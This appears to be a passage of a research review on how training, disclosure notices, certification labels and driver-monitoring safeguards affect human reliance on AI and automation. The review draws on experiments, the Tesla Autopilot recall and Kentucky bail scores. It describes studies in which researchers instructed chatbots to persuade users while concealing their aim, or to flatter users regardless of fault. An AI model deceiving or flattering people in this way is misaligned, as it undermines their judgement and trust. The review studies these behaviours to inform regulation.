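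In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then failed to report the tenth. Of the students who had only heard about failures, 80% missed this fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced them. When the aid failed to report another fault soon afterwards, 22% of the first group and 18% of the second missed it. The first group had apparently learned from one failure what the others had learned in training, where missing a fault harms no one.

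The training also improved only the kind of checking that students had practised. Students who had practised with missing alarms checked more often for unreported faults, but they did not check the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the test, 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with the opposite result, in which practice with wrong diagnoses made people check diagnoses but not look for faults when the aid was silent. Trainers therefore need to include each important kind of failure. The analysis included only 23 students, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

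A larger experiment confirmed the benefit for wrong diagnoses. In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey gave 88 engineering students a similar task and warned all of them to check every diagnosis. The aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When it gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, two of those 44 students followed it (4.5%), compared with nine of the 44 who had not received the early one (20.4%).

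Reichenbach and colleagues also tracked trust and checking in the groups that worked with the aid longest. Trust fell sharply after the early failure and partly recovered as the aid got later diagnoses right, but the effect on checking lasted throughout the session. Students who had seen the early failure looked at 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% for those who had not. Anyone relying on a trust questionnaire an hour after the failure would have wrongly concluded that the lesson was wearing off.

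Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had looked at every reading needed to disprove it, but four of those five seemed not to have taken in what they saw. Laux and Ruschemeier expect expert witnesses to examine overseers' logs, but a witness can't tell from a log whether someone understood a file they opened.

Neither experiment measured how often students rejected correct diagnoses. Seeing a system fail can make people avoid it too much, so practice should also include correct outputs that look strange.

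*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That is right if "prevent" means "eliminate", since two of the students who experienced an early failure still followed the wrong diagnosis. But a fall from 20.4% to 4.5% would be very valuable in a power station.

### Which measures have support

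| Awareness measure | Effect on over-reliance | Effect on under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| General notice that AI can be wrong | Inconsistent while the AI is on; some reduction in carry-over | None found in an easy task |
| Stated error rate | Some reduction; exact wording may not matter | None found in an easy task |
| Reminder of legal responsibility | No increase in checking or improvement in choices | Unknown |
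| Lesson on automation bias | Fewer wrong instructions followed, but problems without an alert still missed | Unknown |
| General AI literacy course | Unknown, without an untrained comparison group | Unknown |
| Signal for each case, with an accuracy figure | Probably reduced, since overall scores rose in one trial | Unknown |
| Practice with failures | Large reductions for the kind of failure practised | Not measured |

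The evidence is strongest for practice with failures, although it comes from students in simulations lasting a few hours. Signals for individual cases are promising, but their effect depends on how well the signal works. A general notice takes so little effort that it is worth including, but a provider that offers nothing else has little reason to expect its customers' staff to catch many more errors.

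Kupfer and colleagues suggest planting errors in the system during normal work and pointing out the ones people overlook. A bank that already gives clerks feedback by mixing old loans with known outcomes into their work could include some with wrong scores and some with surprising but correct scores. The bank could then keep a running estimate of each clerk's over-reliance and under-reliance, which is much better evidence of awareness than a course certificate.

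## Experiments and surveys on disclosure and certification

Employers can train overseers for days and test them afterwards, but the public usually gets only a line of text or a symbol, such as a notice that a chatbot is AI or a mark on a product that has passed an assessment. These may change people's opinion of the system, or of the organisation that uses it, without changing what they do. Most researchers on disclosure and certification have measured opinions, so the few experiments that recorded behaviour are especially useful.

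### Trust in people who admit using AI

*The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports thirteen experiments on how disclosing AI use affects trust. In every experiment, participants trusted people who disclosed using AI less than people who did not. A news article from Schilke and Reimann's university, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), puts the total number of participants at over 5,000. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less.

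Trust still fell when people said that they had used AI only for proofreading or that a human had reviewed its output. It also fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. The loss was smaller among participants who liked technology or thought AI was accurate.

These experiments measured trust in the professor, the firm or the designer, not in the AI. A client might think that the software draws well and that the designer is lazy. In a 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann found that disclosure made people's way of working seem less typical, their commitment weaker and their work less authentic, which lowered trust. A designer could deserve those judgements and still deliver a better poster. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether clients would be right to rely on the poster, or whether they would reject it.

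The findings also help explain why people might break disclosure rules. According to Ober, trust fell further when someone else exposed the use of AI than when the user disclosed it. If disclosure lowered clients' trust in a designer by 20 points and exposure lowered it by 30, the designer would do better to keep quiet unless the chance of exposure was above two-thirds. A disclosure duty that regulators rarely enforce would therefore mainly hurt the people who obey it, a danger that Schilke and Reimann also point out. Fines help by making concealment more expensive.

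### A small average and a wide range

The thirteen experiments were unusually consistent. By contrast, results varied very widely in *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025), which combined 440 results from 76,142 participants on how people respond to AI compared with a human in the same role. On average, people responded less favourably to AI by 0.21 standard deviations. If responses are normally distributed, the average person judging the AI was less favourable than about 58% of those judging the human.

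The 95% confidence interval for this average runs from −0.29 to −0.14, so the average is almost certainly negative. But someone deciding whether to put a notice on a particular chatbot needs the prediction interval, which estimates where the effect in a new study would fall and runs from −1.20 to 0.78. The average person judging the AI would be less favourable than 88% of those judging the human at the lower end, and more favourable than 78% of them at the upper end.

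More studies would narrow the confidence interval but would hardly change the prediction interval, because most of its width comes from real differences between settings. The true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.5. If they are normally distributed, people would respond better to the AI than to the human in about a third of settings, and revealing the use of AI would not lower trust there.

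Some of the differences follow a pattern:

| Results included | Average effect |
|---|---|
| All | −0.21 |
| AI with extensive autonomy | −0.28 |
| AI with limited autonomy | −0.05 |
| AI that performs worse than the human | −0.53 |
| AI that performs as well as the human | −0.23 |
| AI that performs better than the human | −0.11 |
| Transport | −0.80 |
| Operations and management | −0.12 |
| Published from 2015 to 2019 | −0.42 |
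| Published since 2020 | −0.12 |

The figure for limited autonomy is not significantly different from zero, which fits other evidence that people are more comfortable with AI when a human takes part. People also seem to care how well the AI performs, although Zehnle and colleagues could classify its relative performance in only 165 of the 440 results.

The average may already be out of date, since resistance seems to be fading and the most recent of these studies appeared in 2023. Only 67 of the results were for actual behaviour. Their average effect was −0.14, but this could be due to chance, as could its difference from the average for the other results. The meta-analysis also compares AI with a human, whereas a disclosure duty adds a notice where there was none. Customers who have already guessed that they are talking to software learn nothing new from the notice.

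### A chatbot that reveals its purpose

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports an experiment on political persuasion with 1,500 adults in the UK. They were recruited in late July 2026, the week before the disclosure duties in Article 50 of the AI Act took effect. Each participant rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI that argued for the policy, then rated it again. The chatbot was instructed to persuade with facts and evidence and to hide that it was trying to persuade.

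All participants talked to the same chatbot, but the notices differed by group. One group saw none. Another saw the EU's label for AI-generated content on a card before the chat, and a banner during it. The third group's card had the same label and quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim.

Support for the policy rose by an average of 12.6 points without a notice and 13.1 points with the AI label. After adjusting for the policy issue and other factors, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could rule out a difference of more than 3.7 points in either direction. The label also had no meaningful effect on how warmly people felt towards the chatbot or how manipulative they found the conversation.

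Overlooking the label does not explain this result, since 97.8% of those who saw it remembered it. But at least 98% of participants in every group knew that they had talked to an AI, and 29.5% of those who saw no label falsely remembered one. The result therefore applies to chatbots that people already recognise as AI. A convincing AI voice on the telephone might fool many people, so disclosure could have a much larger effect there.

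In the group that saw the chatbot's instructions, support rose by only 6.3 points. These participants mentally argued against the chatbot more, found the conversation more manipulative and felt about five points colder towards it. They also wanted stronger penalties for the campaign behind it. Disclosing the chatbot's purpose thus changed people's attitude to it and reduced its influence on them, while disclosing its nature did neither.

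The experiment cannot show which part of the longer notice worked. People may have resisted because they learned which side the chatbot was arguing for, or that someone had told it to deceive them. An honest campaign would not tell its chatbot to hide its aim, so its disclosure might have a weaker effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also chose 60 issues on which an earlier chatbot had been fairly persuasive, and required participants to exchange at least two rounds of messages. In a real campaign, some people would close the window as soon as they read the notice.

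It is also unclear whether less persuasion means better reliance. Many of the policy questions have no agreed answer, and the chatbot may have offered good evidence. Someone who ignores accurate facts because a campaign supplied them is under-relying on the chatbot. Researchers could test for this by having the chatbot make both true and false claims and measuring how much participants believe each one.

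Article 50 does not require providers to disclose a chatbot's purpose. EU law on political advertising already requires advertisers to identify their sponsors, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest following that example. They would make the disclosure binding and open to audit, because a campaign could otherwise describe a chatbot built to persuade as a neutral source of information.

### Warnings about flattery

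A chatbot can also influence people by agreeing with them. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, asked 2,610 people to talk to a chatbot about a dispute from their own lives, such as one about excluding someone. The researchers instructed the chatbot, a version of GPT-4o, to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and justified.

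One group saw no banner above the chat. A second group read only that the chatbot was AI and not human. A third read that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The fourth read the same warning and that this behavior had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

The plain AI notice had no detectable effect on any measure. The two warnings lowered trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and trust in its performance by 0.11. They also made people slightly less willing to use it again, but left them about as convinced that they had been right in the dispute and about as willing to apologise or make amends.

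The title overstates the contrast between perceptions and influence. The warnings reduced people's belief that they were right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, only slightly less than the 0.11 drop in performance trust. Only one of the two results was statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the effects differ. The data are compatible with a reduction of up to 0.20 in people's belief that they were right, which is more than the 0.15 that Ibrahim and colleagues had chosen as the smallest effect worth caring about. The evidence is firmer on making amends, where the stronger warning had an estimated effect of −0.01 and the data allow for an improvement of at most 0.09.

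Even the effects on trust were small. A drop of 0.18 standard deviations moves an average person from the 50th percentile of trust to about the 43rd. A company that reported this drop as proof of protection would be exaggerating, especially since users might not treat the other person in the dispute any differently. Users' reduced willingness to return could matter if it meant fewer such conversations over several months, but the experiment covered only one.

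The warning about flattery did much less than the disclosure of a political aim. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery works by making people feel understood and cared for, which none of the banners changed, and that people may accept that a warning applies to others but not to themselves. Another likely reason is that the political notice specified exactly what the chatbot would argue, while the flattery warning only described what it might do. Specific information seems to work better for overseers too. However, the two experiments used different models, topics and outcomes, so this explanation needs a direct test.

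In both experiments, telling people that a chatbot was AI did not make them resist its influence, which may be the most useful result for lawmakers. For minors, California's SB 243 requires reminders to take a break as well as disclosure, and neither experiment tested those reminders.

### Labels on true and false claims

A label on a news story or social media post should ideally lower belief in false claims more than belief in true ones. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested the effect of AI labels in two online experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and the UK. Participants rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a human or AI had written them.

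Labeling headlines "AI-generated" makes people more suspicious but no better at telling true from false. It keeps some false headlines from spreading, but also some true ones. Altay and Gilardi found that people took the label to mean that AI had done all the work, not that the headline was false. They might therefore judge a story too harshly when humans had done some of the work.

A label had a worse effect in an experiment in China, where 433 people rated eight posts about science, on subjects such as washing food and preventing eye disease. GPT-4 had written all of them in the style of Weibo, a Chinese social network, and four were false. The survey software randomly marked some posts with a red notice that they had been detected as AI-generated. The notice lowered the credibility of true posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale and raised the credibility of false ones.

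The label therefore made it harder for people to tell the true posts from the false ones. The researchers suspect that people see machines as objective, which makes a false claim that sounds factual more believable, but also see AI as cold and lacking human expertise, which makes a careful explanation less believable. A simpler explanation is that the label made people less certain. The researchers had chosen true posts that people in a preliminary test found credible and false posts that they found fairly implausible, so uncertainty would probably lower the ratings of the true posts and raise those of the false ones.

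With only eight posts, it is hard to know how general this effect is, and Altay and Gilardi found the opposite effect on false headlines. The experiments differed in language, country, type of content and label wording. In both, labels lowered belief in true information and did not help people tell true claims from false ones.

### News readers who check more

A drop in belief matters less if the label also leads people to check the facts. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) measured both trust and checking in a laboratory study of 40 news readers. The articles came with no notice, a one-line notice about AI, or a detailed notice. The detailed notice explained what the AI had done, said that a human had reviewed the article, and gave an address for reporting errors.

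After each article, readers could spend a token to see the source it was based on. Prajod and colleagues told them that tokens were limited, so that checking would seem to use up something scarce. At the end of each session, readers also chose whether to subscribe to the fictional news outlet.

Only the detailed notice lowered trust and subscriptions. Both notices made people check sources more often, and the detailed notice had the larger effect. Because the one-line notice did not measurably change trust, a survey about trust would not have detected its effect on source checking.

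More checking is promising, but the token revealed only a news organisation's name and a headline, and the study did not test whether readers found mistakes. In interviews, readers said they checked mainly out of interest in the topic, with trust the second reason. Trust was the main reason for their decisions about subscribing. The study had only 40 participants, so the size of any effect is also uncertain.

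About two-thirds of the participants preferred the detailed notice, although it lowered trust. This preference is reasonable, since people may want information because it could give them a reason to trust an article less. But publishers can lose subscribers by giving readers the detail they prefer, even when an editor has reviewed the text. Many publishers will be able to avoid this loss by using Article 50's exception for reviewed text.

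### Seals and certificates

In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people about certification and surveyed 302 others, chosen to match the Swiss census. They described low-stakes uses of AI, such as recommending music or planning a route, and high-stakes uses, such as medical diagnosis, hiring and lending. A certification label increased trust and willingness to use AI, especially when the stakes were high. It was less suited to relieving worries about how well the AI performed.

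Later research has produced mixed results. In the three studies in *Beyond Black Boxes* (2026), a simple label raised trust in AI and the intention to use it, and listing the principles behind the label raised that intention further. People who had seen labelled systems also trusted unlabelled ones less. Under the AI Act, a missing CE mark does not imply that a system is poor, because most systems are not high-risk and do not need one. People who learn to look for the mark on credit-scoring software may start to distrust a harmless spelling checker that lacks it.

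*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not affect trust, but did raise it among people who trusted the issuing institution. Participants most wanted seals showing that someone had verified the system, but they understood these seals least. This is a problem for the CE mark, because providers of most high-risk AI systems listed in the Act will assess their own products. People may trust the mark because they assume an independent body did the checking.

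The strongest certificate would be a mathematical proof that a system always behaves in a certain way. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people to imagine investing inherited money through an online bank. Some had an automated adviser with no certificate, some had one certified by a reliable agency, some had one with a proof that it would respect their investment preferences, and others had a certified human adviser.

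These differences had almost no effect on trust or on how much money people handed over. Learning whether the investment had succeeded or failed changed trust far more. People understandably ignore a proof they cannot read, but one investment is poor evidence of an adviser's quality, because a good adviser can lose money in a bad year. A proof that the adviser respects a customer's preferences doesn't guarantee a profit either, so both kinds of evidence need explaining. The money was imaginary, and people might look more closely at certificates if they faced real losses.

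### Certificates on good and bad systems

Higher trust in a certified system is desirable only if its quality justifies it, so experiments need to vary the system's quality as well as its label. *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary by the AI consultancy OwnYourAI, describes an online experiment that varied both. The 644 participants used a reliable or unreliable AI, with or without a certificate, to identify bacterial infestations.

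People gave the certified AI an average trust rating of 3.53 before using it, compared with 3.19 for the uncertified one, and reported being slightly less vigilant with it. After they had used the AI, its reliability mattered most, and the certificate no longer directly affected trust or vigilance. An unreliable AI disappointed people more if it was certified, which lowered their trust in it.

The certificate also led people to follow correct advice more often, particularly from the unreliable AI. This reduces under-reliance, although any extra wrong advice they followed would offset the gain.

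These results suggest that a certificate most influences people who have no experience with the system, and perhaps those who never find out whether its answers were right.

Information about a system's quality can do more than a certificate. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) had participants complete tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews. In each of ten rounds, participants could decide themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems, some of which were poor. The number of poor systems varied between groups. Some participants were told nothing about the systems, while others saw each system's accuracy but not the quality of its data, which also affected its performance.

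Participants without information delegated too little when poor systems were rare and too much when they were common, and they learned little from experience. Those who saw the accuracy scores delegated about as often but usually avoided the poor systems and made better decisions. The improvement was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems, but it shrank when poor systems made up most of the market.

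Disclosure did not change how often customers used AI, but it improved their choice of system. A company that counted only total use would have missed this effect. The result is about the clearest evidence that public information can make reliance more appropriate. It required a measure of quality that people could compare across systems, which neither an AI notice nor a pass mark provides.

Participants still relied too little on good systems when they had complete information. Erlei and colleagues showed a further group both the accuracy and the data quality of each system in a market with many poor ones. This group avoided the poor systems but delegated only about 58% of its predictions to systems that were right 90% of the time. Participants earned around 20% less than they would have by always delegating to those systems. Fear of risk may explain some of this under-reliance, and another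 label would probably not correct it.

The scores in the experiment were also accurate. Erlei and colleagues warn that sellers tend to reveal favourable information and hide the rest. A real vendor could, for example, test its product on easy cases and advertise the result. To make scores comparable, regulators would have to specify the test. Even then, the scores would be most useful to those who choose the software, such as banks.

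### What drivers infer from a name

A system's name is the most prominent information many consumers have about it. In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research organisation funded by insurers, published a survey of more than 2,000 drivers on the names of five driver assistance systems. Each driver heard two of the names, chosen at random, without the carmaker's name or any description of the system.

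Of those asked about Tesla's name "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using it, compared with 33% or less for each of the other names, which included Cadillac's "Super Cruise" and Nissan's "ProPilot Assist". Yet at the time, Super Cruise allowed hands-free driving on some roads and Autopilot did not. Six percent thought it would be safe to nap while using Autopilot, compared with 3% for the other systems.

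Because the names each driver heard were chosen at random, the names must have caused most of the difference. Some drivers had presumably heard of Autopilot, so its reputation may have contributed along with the word itself. Either way, the survey supports the idea behind the UK's planned restrictions on marketing terms, that a name can give people false beliefs about what a car can do. It doesn't show how many owners act on those beliefs after reading the manual and hearing the car's warnings, which would require watching them drive.

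### Attitudes to AI and its regulation

Surveys on AI in general measure behaviour even less directly. In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, working with the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Of those surveyed, 46% were willing to trust AI systems and 70% believed AI needed regulation. Among employees who used AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy.

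The first and last of these figures describe different groups, and people who use AI at work probably trust it more than the average respondent. But together the figures make it doubtful that low public trust protects people from over-reliance. Employees may skip the check because they are busy or because a mistake would do no harm.

Support for regulation is weak evidence about its effects. Someone may want the government to regulate AI because they distrust AI, but that preference doesn't show whether a new law would change their mind or make them check AI's answers more carefully. A general question about trust can't show whether people trust the right systems, because the same person may reasonably trust a spam filter and distrust a chatbot's medical advice.

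## Observation of deployed systems

Researchers can watch people drive, decide cases or examine patients to see how they use a system after a month with it, including whether they check its work. Surveys record only what people say they do. Field data can also show how reliance changes when a rule or safeguard takes effect, although other things usually change at the same time.

### The Autopilot recall

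Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. In August 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency for vehicle safety, began investigating whether Autopilot did enough to keep drivers attentive. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse appeared to play a role (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). It also counted 211 crashes in which a Tesla hit something ahead although an attentive driver would have had time to react (*Additional Information Regarding EA22002*, 2024).

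In December 2023 Tesla recalled every US car it had built with Autopilot, about 2.03 million vehicles. In its filing, Tesla accepted that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". It sent the cars a software update that made visual alerts more prominent and added checks when drivers used automatic steering off motorways or near traffic lights. Drivers who repeatedly failed to show "continuous and sustained driving responsibility", a phrase Teslarati quoted, would eventually lose access to the steering feature.

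By January 2026 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or almost 99%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This completion rate doesn't measure whether drivers of the updated cars watch the road.

In April 2024, within months of Tesla's Autopilot recall, NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. It knew of 20 crashes involving updated cars. Part of the remedy required owners to opt in, and drivers could easily reverse it. When NHTSA tested cars with the cabin camera covered, it found no difference in when warnings began before and after the update, as PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reported.

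The inquiry appears to still be open. NHTSA has a separate investigation into Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more ambitious assistance system. In March 2026 it upgraded that investigation to the stage that typically precedes a recall and expanded it to about 3.2 million vehicles, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature after software fixes*.

The 20 crashes after the update show that it didn't prevent all misuse. Judging whether it reduced misuse would require comparing crashes per mile driven on Autopilot before and after the update. Even a clear fall in that rate could have several causes, because Tesla released other updates outside the recall that seemed to address the same problems.

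Other carmakers' crash reports don't provide a usable comparison because companies learn of crashes in different ways. Tesla submitted 2,439 reports of crashes involving driver assistance between July 2021 and December 2025, about 85% of the US total, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026). The NTSB investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot impose them. Most of Tesla's reports came from data that its cars transmit automatically, while Ford learned of one fatal crash from a message board and of another from the NTSB.

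Tesla could have isolated the recall's effect by sending the update to a random half of the cars a few weeks before the rest and comparing how long drivers in each half looked away from the road. Crashes would be too rare to show much in a few weeks, but lapses of attention are common. Some people would object to delaying a safety fix, though the delay would be short compared with the two years the investigation had already taken.

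### What drivers learn from reminders

*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), followed 14 people who had never used partial automation. After training, each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month while cameras filmed their face, their hands and the road.

At that time, Autopilot measured attention only by the turning force on the steering wheel. If it detected too little, it displayed an icon, a written instruction and a flashing blue light. It then added one tone, two tones, and finally a continuous tone as it slowed the car and locked the driver out of automatic steering for the rest of the trip.

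The drivers received 3,858 reminders in 12,161 miles on Autopilot. Only 72 went beyond the first stage, and 16 ended in a lockout.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-stage reminders per 1,000 miles | 262 | 284 | 328 | 331 |
| Escalated reminders per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Average length of first-stage reminders (seconds) | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
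| Lockouts | 9 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The video suggests that drivers mostly learned the safeguard's timing. Between the first week and the fourth, the share of time around first-stage reminders that they spent with both hands off the wheel rose by 33 percentage points. The share they spent looking away from the road, other than at the car's display, rose by 9 points, as did the share they spent on activities such as eating or using a phone. They also took their hands off the wheel about a second sooner after a reminder ended than in the first week. A regulator that looked only at escalations and lockouts would instead conclude that the safeguard had taught drivers to pay attention.

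IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that some drivers continued their distracting activities between quick moves to stop the alerts. In two-thirds of cases they nudged the wheel, occasionally with a knee. In another 14% they turned a dial on the wheel, which Autopilot also accepted as a sign of attention. David Harkey, the institute's president, said that if you teach people that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds", they will do that.

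It is harder to say whether these drivers became less safe. Multiplying the estimated number of reminders by their average length gives about 16 minutes of warnings per 1,000 miles in the first week and 17 in the fourth. By the fourth week, the drivers were having many short lapses instead of a few long ones, and long lapses are probably more dangerous. The lockouts may have deterred people too, but one driver accounted for 12 of the 16, so the decline in lockouts mostly reflects that driver's behavior.

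The sensor also measured attention poorly. In about half of the first-stage reminders, the driver already had a hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it enough. The reminders also drew drivers' eyes from the road to the central display. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time in the ten seconds before a first-stage reminder and 56% of the time during it.

Mueller and colleagues had no comparison group without reminders, and their drivers were getting used to an unfamiliar car as well as to Autopilot. They analysed behaviour only around the reminders, so they could not show whether inattention rose overall. Randomly assigning drivers of the same model to different reminder intervals, and filming every trip, would have separated the effect of the reminders from that of growing familiarity.

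A second IIHS study shows how easily someone could misjudge a safeguard by comparing drivers before and after its introduction. For *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) lent 29 people a 2017 Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist for four weeks each. Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the study. The first update made automatic steering available more continuously, and the second gave the reminders clearer icons and more urgent sounds. The researchers divided the drivers into three groups by software version and measured how much of their motorway time they spent on tasks such as eating, grooming or handling a phone.

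| Group | Driving manually, weeks 1–2 | Driving manually, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before both updates (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% |
| After the steering update (10) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| After the reminder update too (9) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% |

The drivers with the strongest reminders were the most distracted, but the reminders may not have caused this. For this last group, Reagan and colleagues recruited people who drove more on motorways, and changed the training to emphasise the system's benefits instead of its limits. Any of these differences could have affected distraction, including the training, which resembles what an awareness duty regulates. To isolate the effect of the reminders, the researchers would have had to recruit one pool of drivers, train them identically and randomly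 assign the software.

Some of the figures also come from very little driving. The second group used Pilot Assist for only about 0.6 hours in the last two weeks, so its 24.7% represents about nine minutes of distraction. The first two groups' increases are consistent with people relaxing as they get used to a system, but they don't establish how large the effect is.

The AAA Foundation's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior Under Partial Vehicle Automation* studied 30 drivers and found signs of a higher mental workload with automation than without it. It suggested that drivers may have been paying more attention to their surroundings, in contrast to other evidence of inattention. These results came from the experimental part of the study, in which people performed a set task while driving, and they may behave differently when alone on a familiar commute.

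### Steering sensors and cameras

A camera can detect whether a driver is looking at the road, while a steering sensor provides only indirect evidence. AAA's *Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring Systems* (2022) compared the two types of system on the road, using drivers who deliberately looked away. When drivers looked down with their hands off the wheel, camera-based systems warned them 50 seconds sooner than steering-based systems, and test drivers were engaged for about five times as much of the time, according to Crawford County Now. The steering-based systems allowed up to 5.65 minutes of continuous distraction, or about six miles at 65 mph. The test shows that cameras detect inattention faster, but it did not measure how ordinary drivers would respond to them over several months.

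Drivers seem willing to accept cameras that monitor them. In a 2025 IIHS survey reported by Claims Journal (2025), nearly nine in ten drivers with Subaru's camera-based monitor said they used it most or all of the time. This is a good sign for a rule that requires cameras, since people can switch off a feature they dislike. But drivers who leave the monitor on may still not watch the road.

Newer evidence shows that drivers can also avoid warnings from camera-based monitoring, even without trying to. The NTSB's 2026 report examined two fatal crashes in which drivers were using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free assistance system. BlueCruise first warned drivers after they had looked away from the road for five continuous seconds. In the last five seconds before a crash in San Antonio, the driver looked at the central screen for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and glanced at the road for 0.4, 0.4 and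 0.2 seconds. Each glance at the road reset the timer. The NTSB estimated that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, during which he received two warnings.

In the other crash, in Philadelphia, the camera recorded the driver as looking at the windscreen, although she was probably using a phone. Investigators had another person sit in the same model and hold a phone at the top of the steering wheel. Whenever that person looked at the phone, the system recorded them as looking at the windscreen. The NTSB concluded that the Philadelphia driver could have used her phone in this position without getting a warning.

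Better software could fix part of this. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, rewards systems that also warn drivers who look away for a total of ten seconds within any 30. The driver must look at the road for two full seconds to reset the count, so three glances of less than half a second would not be enough. Euro NCAP also tests whether the system can detect a phone held at the top of the wheel.

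The NTSB considers BlueCruise's combination of camera and steering sensor better than a steering sensor alone, which seems right. But we can't tell from two crashes how often cameras prevent them, because investigators only examine crashes that happened. The United States has no performance standard for driver monitoring, unlike countries that apply the UN vehicle rules.

An EU rule on distraction warnings may soon provide better evidence. The EU has required these warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. If insurers recorded mileage and whether driver assistance was on, researchers could compare cars of the same model built shortly before and after July 2026. They would still need to check that carmakers had not added other safety features at the same time.

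### A risk score that Kentucky's judges had to consult

Drivers often rely too much on a machine they are supposed to supervise, whereas judges in Kentucky often declined to rely on a machine's output when the law encouraged them to. A 2011 law required judges to consider a score of a defendant's risk of missing court or committing another crime before deciding on bail. If the score was low or moderate, the judge was to release the defendant without requiring money, unless the judge gave a reason not to.

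In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Stevenson (2018) studied more than a million Kentucky criminal cases. Judges substantially changed the kind of bail they set when the state's risk assessment law took effect, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly. These changes faded over the next few years as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crimes by people awaiting trial also increased.

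Those last results make it hard to say that the judges under-relied on the scores. Nobody can observe whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have appeared in court, so it is unclear how often the judges rejected a correct score. Some of the overrides were probably sensible. The study does show that a legal duty to consult an output can have a weak and temporary effect on decisions when the decision-maker can easily give a reason for departing from it.

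Judges also relied on the score selectively. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) found that Black and white defendants were released without money bail at similar rates before the law. Afterwards the rate rose to just over 25% for Black defendants and more than 35% for white defendants. Part of the gap arose because judges in whiter counties changed their behaviour more. But among defendants with moderate scores, judges also overrode the recommendation more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants.

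Stevenson, by contrast, found no effect on racial disparities in detention after accounting for different regional trends. The two results are compatible. Albright studied the bail that judges initially set, while Stevenson studied who remained in jail, and some defendants pay bail and are released. Differences between counties also explain part of the gap Albright found, and Stevenson's adjustment removes those differences.

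For a lawmaker, the selective overrides are the more worrying result. A judge is left in charge to notice what the score misses. If judges use that discretion more generously for one group, people with the same score will be treated differently, and an audit of the scoring software alone will not find the problem.

The 2011 law also changed drug penalties and required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, so it changed which defendants came before a judge as well as what the judge had to read. Kentucky introduced a different scoring tool in 2013, which makes it harder to tell how the effect faded.

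Random assignment can remove these problems. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making*, randomly varied whether a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, received a report with risk scores and a bail recommendation in each case. They found that providing the report made little overall difference to the judge's decisions. The experiment isolates the effect of seeing the scores and recommendation together, but it doesn't test the effect of having to give a reason for departing from the recommendation, which Kentucky's law also required.

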